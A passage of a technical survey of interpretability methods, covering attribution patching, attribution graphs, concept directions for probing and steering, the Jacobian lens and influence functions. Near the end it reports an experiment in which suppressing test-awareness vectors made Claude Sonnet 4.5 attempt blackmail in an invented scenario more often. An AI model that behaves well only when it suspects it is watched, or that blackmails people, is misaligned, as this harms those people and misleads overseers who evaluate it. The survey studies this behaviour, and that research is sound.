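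The correction matters most for components near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score of 1.32 had flagged the estimate as unreliable, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. The score is less precise when applied to all components. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

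Exact measurements can also correct forecasts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched 256 neurons in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B. Some of these neurons formed a representative sample, and they added the sample's median forecast error to the forecasts for all the unmeasured neurons. This gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest forecasts. The sample has to be representative, because a correction estimated from the largest forecasts alone raised the error in eight of nine settings across three models.

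These methods all correct for curvature, which is a separate problem from using an adjoint where an inverse is needed. For the linear feature that adds two pixels, H is zero, so the second-order correction leaves the gradient at (1, 1), which still doesn't show which pixel was bright.

Even exact patching can miss a component's effect when it changes one component at a time. If the output is the larger of two values that are both 1, setting either to 0 has no effect, but setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account of n components would need 2ⁿ runs. They instead train a ranking of components by patching groups of every size. On a public benchmark that measures how much of a behaviour remains when only the top-ranked components keep their own values, the ranking scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.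 Rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from it mainly on MLP blocks, the parts of a language model that process each token separately, and much less on attention heads.

### Attribution graphs

Another way to deal with curvature is to hold some of the network's nonlinear parts fixed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a language model's MLP blocks with a large set of features trained to imitate them. Only a few features are active on any token, and people can usually label them. For one prompt, the researchers add back the imitation's error and hold fixed both how much each token attends to the others and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear.

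An attribution graph draws these effects as arrows. An arrow's strength is the source feature's activation times the derivative of the target feature's input with respect to that activation. A backward pass through the frozen network computes this derivative. The arrows entering a feature add up exactly to its input (before any threshold), so by construction they give each source's contribution to that input in the frozen network. Whether the original network works the same way has to be tested empirically.

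Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "36+59=" with 95, and the graph contained separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model output 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. This interpretation has limits, since reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

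In a broader test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The frozen network also predicted the direction of a change well one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the errors grew considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore useful for forming hypotheses, but testing them still requires intervening on the model.

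Freezing attention also removes some explanations altogether. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but can't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part of the computation.

### Jacobian Scopes and the output metric

Patching the names prompt measures one score, but a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To find which earlier tokens influenced a prediction, we have to choose which changes in the output to measure. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to choose. Let Jₜ be the Jacobian of the model's final internal state y with respect to the vector that represents token t. The token's influence is ‖vᵀJₜ‖, the length of a single VJP.

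| Method | Direction v | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The output weights of one chosen token | That token's score |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which changing y alters the probabilities most | The whole set of probabilities |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of y itself | The model's confidence |

Fisher Scope gets its direction from a metric on the output. Suppose a model is choosing between two equally likely words. Raising both words' scores by 1 leaves the probabilities at 50% each, while raising one score by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes them to 88% and 12%. The ordinary metric treats the two changes as equally large. The Fisher metric measures the variance of the score changes under the model's own probabilities, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

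If F is this metric expressed in terms of y, a small change δ to token t shifts the probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½ δᵀJₜᵀFJₜδ. JₜᵀFJₜ is a normal operator with a different output metric. The metric only makes the map ignore internal changes that don't affect the probabilities, and nothing is inverted. Fisher Scope keeps only the strongest direction of F, which takes one backward pass. Using 256 directions barely improved the results.

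Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recording how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models and two datasets: LAMBADA, where the last word of a passage depends on distant clues, and German–English translation. Three of the 12 settings appear here. A larger fall indicates better scores.

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5-1.5B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
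|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.34 |
| Input times gradient | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.77 | 1.20 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.86 | 0.99 |

Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly outperform the established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 settings. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on Gemma-3 4B translation. The result is surprising because neither scope is given the correct token, yet the test measures only that token's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely predictions depend on the same tokens that move the whole distribution.

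However, the margins are often small, and the comparison picked the best scope and the best established method in each setting after the results were known, which favours the side with more methods to choose from. The Fisher metric also can't explain all of the improvement, because Temperature Scope does not use it and still did better than Fisher Scope on LAMBADA with both Qwen models. A safer conclusion is that attributions based on the whole distribution usually rank tokens better than those based on one score. The test also checks only the ranking, since replacing a token with zeros is a large change and the gradient describes small ones.

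### Interference weights

A gradient can correctly measure a connection that serves no purpose in the network. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions for different features have to overlap. When one feature is active, this overlap produces some signal for others.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this in a network that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to get them back:

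x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the effective connection from feature j to feature i. Ideally all off-diagonal entries would be zero, but 20 dimensions are too few for that.

Training can arrange five features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. If feature 1 alone is active with strength 1, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU remove everything except feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, the result is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5), and after the bias and the ReLU only feature 2 remains, which was not active in the input. The arrangement works as long as features are rarely active together.

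WᵀW has the form of a normal operator. Each of its columns resembles a point-spread function, and the false signal for feature 2 corresponds to a false reflector. This analogy is based on shared algebra and has limits. A geophysicist blurs the image by choosing to apply an adjoint, whereas the crosstalk is part of the network's own calculation. Least-squares inversion also would not remove the crosstalk from the pentagon, because the two singular values of W are equal and its pseudoinverse is therefore just Wᵀ divided by 2.5. The crosstalk remains because W has a null space, and knowing that few features are active at once helps to remove it.

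*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that crosstalk can reinforce the right signal when features that tend to occur together have overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues therefore consider defining an interference weight as a connection whose removal does not make the model worse. They ask readers to treat their results as preliminary.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such connections in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores. These connections are products of different matrices for writing and reading, so they no longer have the form WᵀW. To spell ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to follow "IN" with "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions". That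 continuation never occurs in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse, but other parts of the network outweigh it.

The size of a connection is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Turner and colleagues instead used the Fisher metric to estimate how much each connection changes the output probabilities on real text. By this measure, the link from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times weaker than the strongest ones from "IN". Pruning by this measure worked far better than pruning by raw size. The model's prediction error, or loss, was about 3.3 nats at the end of training. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised it by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

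Low effectiveness does not prove that a connection is interference, since a connection can be both helpful and weak. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections reduced the loss on average. The 30% that remained after the first cut amount to about 99 million connections, or 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, performance fell sharply. They suspect that a different choice of features would give a sparser description.

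## Experiments on directions that detect or insert a concept

Activation patching changes existing parts of a network, such as attention heads and neurons. Many concepts, such as truthfulness, have no neuron of their own, so researchers look for directions that represent them. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer. Its inner product with the activations gives a score that can detect the concept. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, called steering, can make the network behave as if the concept were more strongly present. Researchers often use the same direction for both, but the best direction for detecting a concept is not necessarily the best for steering.

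### Concept activation vectors

To build a concept activation vector, a researcher runs images with and without the concept through a classifier, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear model to tell the two groups apart. The linear model's weights are the vector. TCAV, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, computes the inner product of this vector with the gradient of a class score to estimate how fast the score would change if the concept became stronger. The TCAV score is the fraction of images containing the concept for which this product is positive, so 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence.

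This is a sensitivity claim, so the gradient is the right operation, but the weights are the wrong vector because they are a filter and the claim is about the pattern, which is how the concept appears in the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

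One of their toy cases has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and a class score of a₁ − a₂. The concept raises both activations equally, along (1, 1), so it has no effect on the score. Suppose the activations also contain noise, with variance 1 in a₁ and 4 in a₂. The best linear detector gives less weight to the noisier activation and is proportional to (1, 0.25). Its inner product with the gradient, (1, −1), is 0.75, which wrongly implies that the concept raises the score. The inner product of the pattern, (1, 1), with the gradient is 0, which is correct.

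Another toy case multiplies one activation by 1,000, which shrinks the filter's entry for it by the same factor. If the later weights shrink to compensate, the gradient's entry also shrinks by 1,000, so the product of the two entries falls by a factor of a million even though the network's output is the same. The pattern's entry grows by 1,000, so its product with the gradient doesn't change. Unlike a gradient times a filter, a gradient times a change in activations doesn't depend on the units.

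Pahde and colleagues tested real networks on three datasets. They added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds. They took the difference between each image's activations with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to this direction than the filter was, but the filter was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The first result nearly follows from the definitions, because the pattern is also a difference between activations with and without the concept.

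The effect on later uses, such as TCAV, is more informative. A single part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class of bird, so the classifier had to rely on that part. TCAV detected this dependence perfectly in all three networks tested when it used the pattern, but only in ResNet18 when it used filters.

Pahde and colleagues also retrained classifiers to ignore unwanted cues by penalizing any change in the class score caused by movement along the vector. In VGG16, the share of LRP relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54–60% with the filters. For ResNet18, accuracy on lesion photographs that all carried the timestamp rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern, compared with 60% with the best filter. But the pattern also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 84% to 76%, while the filters kept it at 82% or more. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters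 for deciding whether a concept is present.

### A head-to-head test of detecting and steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two jobs in three language models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Instead of testing just two directions, they tested a whole family between the filter and the pattern,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. With a small λ, the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which examples of the same group vary a lot, which helps detection. With a very large λ, only Δμ remains. The formula has the same form as the damped inverse in the first section. Here the inversion is what makes a good detector, although it inverts a covariance and not a Jacobian.

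A stronger push along a direction usually has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. They tested truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, using restaurant and shop reviews.

Detection worked best when λ was about equal to τ, the average variance per activation. At that setting, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering worked best when λ was between 10τ and 316τ, which gives a direction much closer to Δμ. The best detector of truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. A sweep over ten layers found the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

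The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better. Most of this gain came from a mismatch between the texts used for detection and for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, though the best directions for detection and steering still differed.

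Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another. Suppose a linear map M, fitted on ordinary text, predicts model A's activations from model B's, so that h_A ≈ Mh_B + b. A detector w for model A gives the score wᵀh_A ≈ (Mᵀw)ᵀh_B plus a constant, so the matching detector for model B is Mᵀw. A steering direction is a change in the activations, so it needs a forward map from A to B. Detectors kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while Δμ kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect and did worse than the detector in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Errors in the maps may explain part of the steering loss.

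Other evidence suggests that one direction can often both detect and insert a concept adequately. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that directions for detecting concepts can also steer, and calls this perhaps its most surprising finding. It also notes that the vectors for detecting and steering can be very different even when both operations are linear. For example, a direction that distinguishes two languages doesn't necessarily translate one into the other.

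### Linear relation decoding

Directions can also come from a model's own Jacobian, without training a classifier. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models complete statements such as "Miles Davis plays the", where the answer is "trumpet". Let s be the model's internal state at the subject, "Davis", in a middle layer, and o the final state from which the model predicts the answer. They approximated the calculation in between by

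o ≈ βWs + b.

W is the average Jacobian of o with respect to s over eight examples of the same relation, and b is the average remainder. The factor β, 2.25 for the model GPT-J, corrects for the Jacobian's underestimate of how much o changes from one subject to another. This error comes from linearization, and inverting W would not remove it.

Across 47 relations, this forward map gave the same next word as GPT-J 59% of the time on average, and 43% without the factor β. Agreement varied widely between relations. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J itself answered correctly for dozens of companies.

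To make the model say "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues took the final state o′ from a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and changed the subject's state by

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o),

where W⁺ is a pseudoinverse that uses only the largest singular values. The edits made the new answer the model's top prediction 81% of the time on average. This closely matched the success of copying in the guitarist's whole state, which the edit is meant to approximate. Writing the answer's own vector into the subject's position gave different results, so the edit does not simply plant the answer there. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of singular values for each relation to give the best edits, which may flatter the average.

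They avoided full inversion because dividing by the smallest singular values amplifies noise. Success increased as they used more singular values, up to about 256, and then declined. The forward map's accuracy stayed stable over the same range because the small singular values barely affect a forward calculation.

The edit requires finding a change in the subject's state that would produce a given change in the output. This is an inverse problem, so a regularized pseudoinverse is appropriate. None of the baselines used the transpose, Wᵀ(o′ − o), which might also have changed the answer. The experiment therefore shows that partial inversion beats full inversion, but it doesn't show whether partial inversion beats an adjoint.

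Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverted map to detect and edit concepts. For a concept such as "located in France", they subtracted b from the state for "France", applied W⁺, and scaled the result to length 1. To detect the concept, they took the inner product of this vector with a city's state. To edit, they subtracted the old concept's vector and added the new one. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, a weaker requirement than making it the top prediction. The table gives their results for Llama2-7b.

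| Direction | Correct detection | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation map | 81% | 78% |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 73% | 69% |
| Average activation for the concept | 70% | 55% |

Here one direction was best at both detecting and inserting a concept, and editing with average activations worked worse than editing with classifier weights. This seems to contradict Sadeghi and Becker, but the experiments differ in important ways. Chanin and colleagues did not equalize side effects. Average activations for different countries are also similar, so scaling two of them to length 1 and subtracting one from the other leaves a short vector, which may have made the edit too weak.

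Later work has mostly tested the forward map. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the average Jacobian works nearly as well without b for relations between word forms, but did not test edits. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) replaced lists of correct answers with linear probes trained to match the model's output probabilities.

### The Jacobian lens

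The Jacobian lens extends the same approximation from one relation to any word that the model might say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute how the state h at one token in a middle layer affects the final state at that token and every later one. They average these Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. The readout is

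W_U norm(Jh),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns a final state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The words with the highest scores are those that h tends to make the model say, now or later, on average over many contexts.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The logit lens, an older method, applies W_U directly to h without J and works less well in earlier layers. The tuned lens replaces J with a linear map trained to match the model's output. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens tends to show the answer rather than intermediate steps such as "spider".

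The lens also assigns each word a direction, its lens vector v = Jᵀu, where u is the word's row in W_U. Because Jᵀ is the adjoint of J, ⟨v, h⟩ equals ⟨u, Jh⟩, the word's score before the rescaling.

The transpose is easy to omit. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) write the lens vector as Ju, rather than Jᵀu, in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*. Ju is defined because J is square, but it generally differs from Jᵀu. If J = [[1, 1], [0, 0.1]] and u = (1, 0), the correct lens vector is (1, 1), while Ju is (1, 0). The missing transpose may be only a misprint, and a dot-product test would show whether the code has the same error.

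### Reading, steering and separating overlapping concepts

The lens papers use these vectors in four ways, which require different operations.

| Use | Calculation | Operation | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | ⟨v, h⟩ for every word | Forward | How much h contributes to a word's score in the averaged linear model |
| Steering | h + αv | Adjoint | How sensitive the output is to a push towards the word |
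| Sparse decomposition | Find a few lens vectors that add up to roughly h | Regularized inversion | Which word concepts h contains |
| Coordinate swap | Exchange the amounts of two lens vectors in h | Pseudoinverse | How the output responds to replacing one concept with another |

Suppose the lens vectors for two words are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and the state h equals v₁. Reading h by taking its dot product with each vector gives scores of 1 and 0.8. Both scores correctly forecast what the model is disposed to say, but the second is misleading as evidence that h contains the second concept, because it comes from the overlap between v₁ and v₂. The same overlap affects steering, since adding v₁ to the state raises the second word's score by 0.8.

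Sparse decomposition instead looks for amounts c₁ and c₂ such that c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ = h, and finds (1, 0). A real model has more words than dimensions, so many combinations fit. Gurnee and colleagues choose among them by allowing only positive amounts and usually at most 25 words, and they accept an approximate fit. The resulting list omits most of the state. Lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would.

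*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) uses both decomposition and ranking by inner product to interpret the direction that separates a model's normal behaviour as an assistant from role-playing. The direction was computed in 31 languages, and in 26 of them the decomposition picked "recommendations" or "policies" first. The decomposition allows only positive amounts, so it describes only one end of the direction. Ranking all words by inner product also gave words related to assistance at one end, but showed Chinese literary terms at the other.

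A coordinate swap puts v₁ and v₂ into the columns of a matrix V, computes the amounts c = V⁺h, exchanges them, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. In the example, the amounts (1, 0) become (0, 1), and h becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is v₂. The pseudoinverse is the right choice for the swap because the inner products Vᵀh = (1, 0.8) are similar numbers. Exchanging them instead would move h only to (0.96, 0.12), and the first word would still have the higher score.

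The decomposition and the swap undo the overlap between lens vectors, each of which is still an adjoint direction, but they don't invert J. The swap therefore differs from the edit by Hernandez and colleagues, which inverts the Jacobian to find a change that would produce a chosen output.

### What the lens interventions changed

Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the legs prompt changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 factual questions that also had an unspoken intermediate step, a swap made the matching new answer the top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

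The "spider" vector might partly encode the answer "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues applied swaps at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines its number of legs.

Another experiment swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that each required a different fact about them. For example, the same swap of France for China should change the capital, the language and the continent. The swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst.

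Two further experiments tested whether lens vectors matter more than other directions. The researchers obtained a concept's direction from average activations, without using the lens. They then split it into a part made of a few lens vectors and the remainder.

| Test | Lens part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The model names an item it was asked to think of | 59% | 5% |
| The model answers a question with an unspoken step | 61% | 28% |

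In the first test, the lens part held only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance, but the researchers rescaled both parts to the same size. This favours the lens part because a lens vector is an averaged gradient of a word's score. To first order, no other step of the same length raises that averaged score more. The second test is better evidence because the swapped concept is not the word the model has to output. When the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

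The swaps had no effect on some tasks. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 normally names García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it name Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the readout without affecting a given task, and only an intervention can show whether the word affects that task.

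### Criticism and replication

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is an outside review of the work, written at Anthropic's invitation. The reviewer is persuaded that models store intermediate steps in a form that the lens can partly read, but expects errors in the lens vectors to do more damage when the vectors are used to intervene than when they are used to read. Removing an imperfect vector removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder in the opposite direction to compensate also pushes along the error.

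The reviewer also expects false positives and missed concepts, partly because the lens has vectors only for single vocabulary entries. The reviewer considers the readout more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

The criticism is strongest for experiments in which the model writes a long response. Gurnee and colleagues removed lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 responded to an invented scenario in which it could blackmail someone. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. They concluded that awareness of being tested had helped restrain the model. The reviewer objects that the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing those words, and that their absence then affected the rest of the response, but still expects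 some real effect.

The reviewer and two colleagues also tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Swaps between languages worked, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the replication contained mistakes. On factual questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. The results therefore do not rule out that, in this model, the intermediate vector contains part of the answer.

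Komanduri and colleagues use the lens to measure how sensitive an answer is to a push in one direction, a use that suits steering better because the vector doesn't have to represent the concept exactly. They find the word that most often tops the readout in the last ten layers, then push towards or away from it with increasing strength until the model changes its answer. Across three open models and five sets of questions, wrong answers changed after a smaller push than correct ones on average. The size of the push distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.75.

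## Retraining experiments on the influence of training examples

Gradients can also help trace a model's behaviour to its training data. If a language model gives a wrong answer, its developer may want to find the documents that led to it. Researchers can check directly whether they have found the right documents by removing them, retraining the model and seeing whether the answer changes, though this takes a lot of compute. Some attribution methods apply an inverse to the gradient and others don't, so retraining can show how much the inverse helps.

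### The influence formula

Suppose a network's weights θ minimize J(θ), the average loss over N training examples. To remove one example gradually, we subtract (ε/N)L(θ) from J(θ), where L is the loss on that example and ε rises from 0 to 1. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) − (ε/N)∇L(θ) = 0.

The best θ changes with ε. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dθ/dε) = g/N, where g = ∇L is the training gradient and H is the Hessian, here the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the weights. Removing the example (ε = 1) therefore changes the weights by about H⁻¹g/N. If t is the gradient of the loss on a test question, that loss changes by about

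tᵀH⁻¹g/N.

A positive value means the model would do worse on the question if trained without the example. Statisticians developed this formula, the influence function, in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep networks in 2017.

Influence is a kind of sensitivity, but the earlier sensitivity claims needed only transposes. This one needs an inverse because the trained weights are the solution of an equation. In Plessix's adjoint-state recipe, H⁻¹t is the adjoint state of that equation. Backpropagation can solve its own adjoint equation layer by layer without dividing, but H lacks the structure that makes this possible.

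The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that H is invertible. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) objects that the Hessians of modern networks are not invertible. In practice, researchers approximate H and add a damping term, λI.

### Gradient similarity

Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves tᵀg, the gradient similarity. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that TracIn, a method from 2020, sums these products over several checkpoints, or saved copies of the network, weighting them by the learning rate. With one checkpoint, TracIn gives the same ranking as gradient similarity.

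Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that gradient similarity correctly predicts the effect of a different change, one more training step on the example. That step changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the step size, and so changes the test loss by about −ηtᵀg. The inverse also accounts for how the other examples constrain the weights.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, with H = diag(100, 1) and t = (1, 1). Two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.5).

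| Calculation | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, no inverse | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inverse, λ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Inverse, λ = 10 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Inverse, λ = 98 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Inverse, λ = 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |

Similarity ranks the first example higher, but the inverse reverses the order. The training loss rises 100 times as steeply when the first weight moves, so removing the first example hardly changes that weight. Damping above 98 restores the original order.

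### The match with least-squares migration

Let G be the matrix of output derivatives with respect to the weights, with one row for each output on each training example. If the loss is half the squared error, H equals GᵀG/N plus a term that multiplies the network's second derivatives by its remaining errors. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) notes that this term becomes negligible as the errors approach zero. Dropping it gives the Gauss–Newton approximation. For other losses, a matrix describing the curvature of the loss goes between Gᵀ and G.

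Let e contain the network's error on one example and zeros for all the others. The training gradient is Gᵀe, an adjoint image of that error in the space of weights. Removing the example moves the weights by (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀe, the least-squares image. This is the change in weights that comes closest to changing the example's output by its error while leaving the other outputs unchanged. GᵀG therefore has the same role as LᵀL in least-squares migration. This comparison is based on the shared algebra, since Hong and colleagues write only about networks.

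### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution method predicts the results of retraining. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, calculate it as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with half the training data.
2. Retrain the model on each subset, using several random seeds, and average the results on a test question.
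3. Predict each result by adding up the method's scores for the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, and average it over 100 test questions.

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the results. To compute the score for GPT-2, Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune 1,000 models. The score assumes that the effects of individual training examples can be summed. If two training documents are identical, removing either may change little, while removing both may make the model lose a fact.

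*TRAK* (2023) used this score to compare its method with TracIn and earlier influence functions. The method linearizes the network and compresses the gradients with a random projection before applying an inverse. According to Wang and colleagues, influence functions did poorly in this comparison and some others, sometimes worse than plain gradient products. Either the influence formula was wrong for deep networks, or researchers had computed the inverse badly.

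### Scores with better inverses

The early studies used LiSSA, which approximates the inverse by repeated small corrections and may need thousands of them. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps of size α has about the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ). In the two-weight example, with α = 0.005 and a starting value of zero, the first example's score is within 0.1% of its final value after ten steps, while the second example's score has reached only 5%. After 100 steps, the second score has reached 39%.

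A faster approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature as a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, used EK-FAC as a preconditioner for the repeated corrections and usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

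ASTRA reached a linear datamodeling score of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained networks often raised this to 0.6. The gain was largest for a convolutional image classifier, where averaged ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC 0.25. ASTRA also beat TracIn and TRAK in most settings. This is good evidence that poorly approximated inverses caused much of the earlier failure.

Wang and colleagues then tested which part of the inverse matters by keeping only the directions in which the curvature exceeded a threshold, using two small image datasets. The scores fell considerably without the low-curvature directions, which damping and early stopping suppress most. These directions contained information that the method needed, whereas the weakest components in seismic imaging are often mostly noise. Heavy damping can therefore make the calculation stable and still give the wrong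 ranking.

Hong and colleagues trained networks small enough for the full Hessian to be computed. The networks classified 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, and the researchers retrained them about 5,000 times for each setting. The exact Hessian generally scored highest, followed by Gauss–Newton, Gauss–Newton with each layer treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC. After ten passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with Gauss–Newton accounted for 72% of the drop in score from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. After 1,000 passes, when the networks' remaining errors were presumably smaller, it accounted for only 5%. The experiments compared better and worse inverses but did not include plain similarity.

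### Retraining language models

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compared EK-FAC, K-FAC and TracIn on GPT-2. EK-FAC best predicted the results of retraining.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the documents that each method ranked highest for a set of facts, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found more influential documents. The table gives the results for the largest number of removed documents.

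| Method | Inverse | Fall with the usual loss | Fall with the revised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | No | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | Yes | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | Yes | 30% | 46% |

The revised loss addresses a problem that the inverse does not solve. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, the usual cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, it is only 1% as large, so a document from which the model learned a fact well can have almost no gradient. Yu and colleagues therefore used the log-odds. For similarity and EK-FAC, the last column also reflects counting only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document, which made a difference of at most six points. EK-FAC beat similarity by 23 points with either loss, but TRAK's inverse helped very little until the loss changed.

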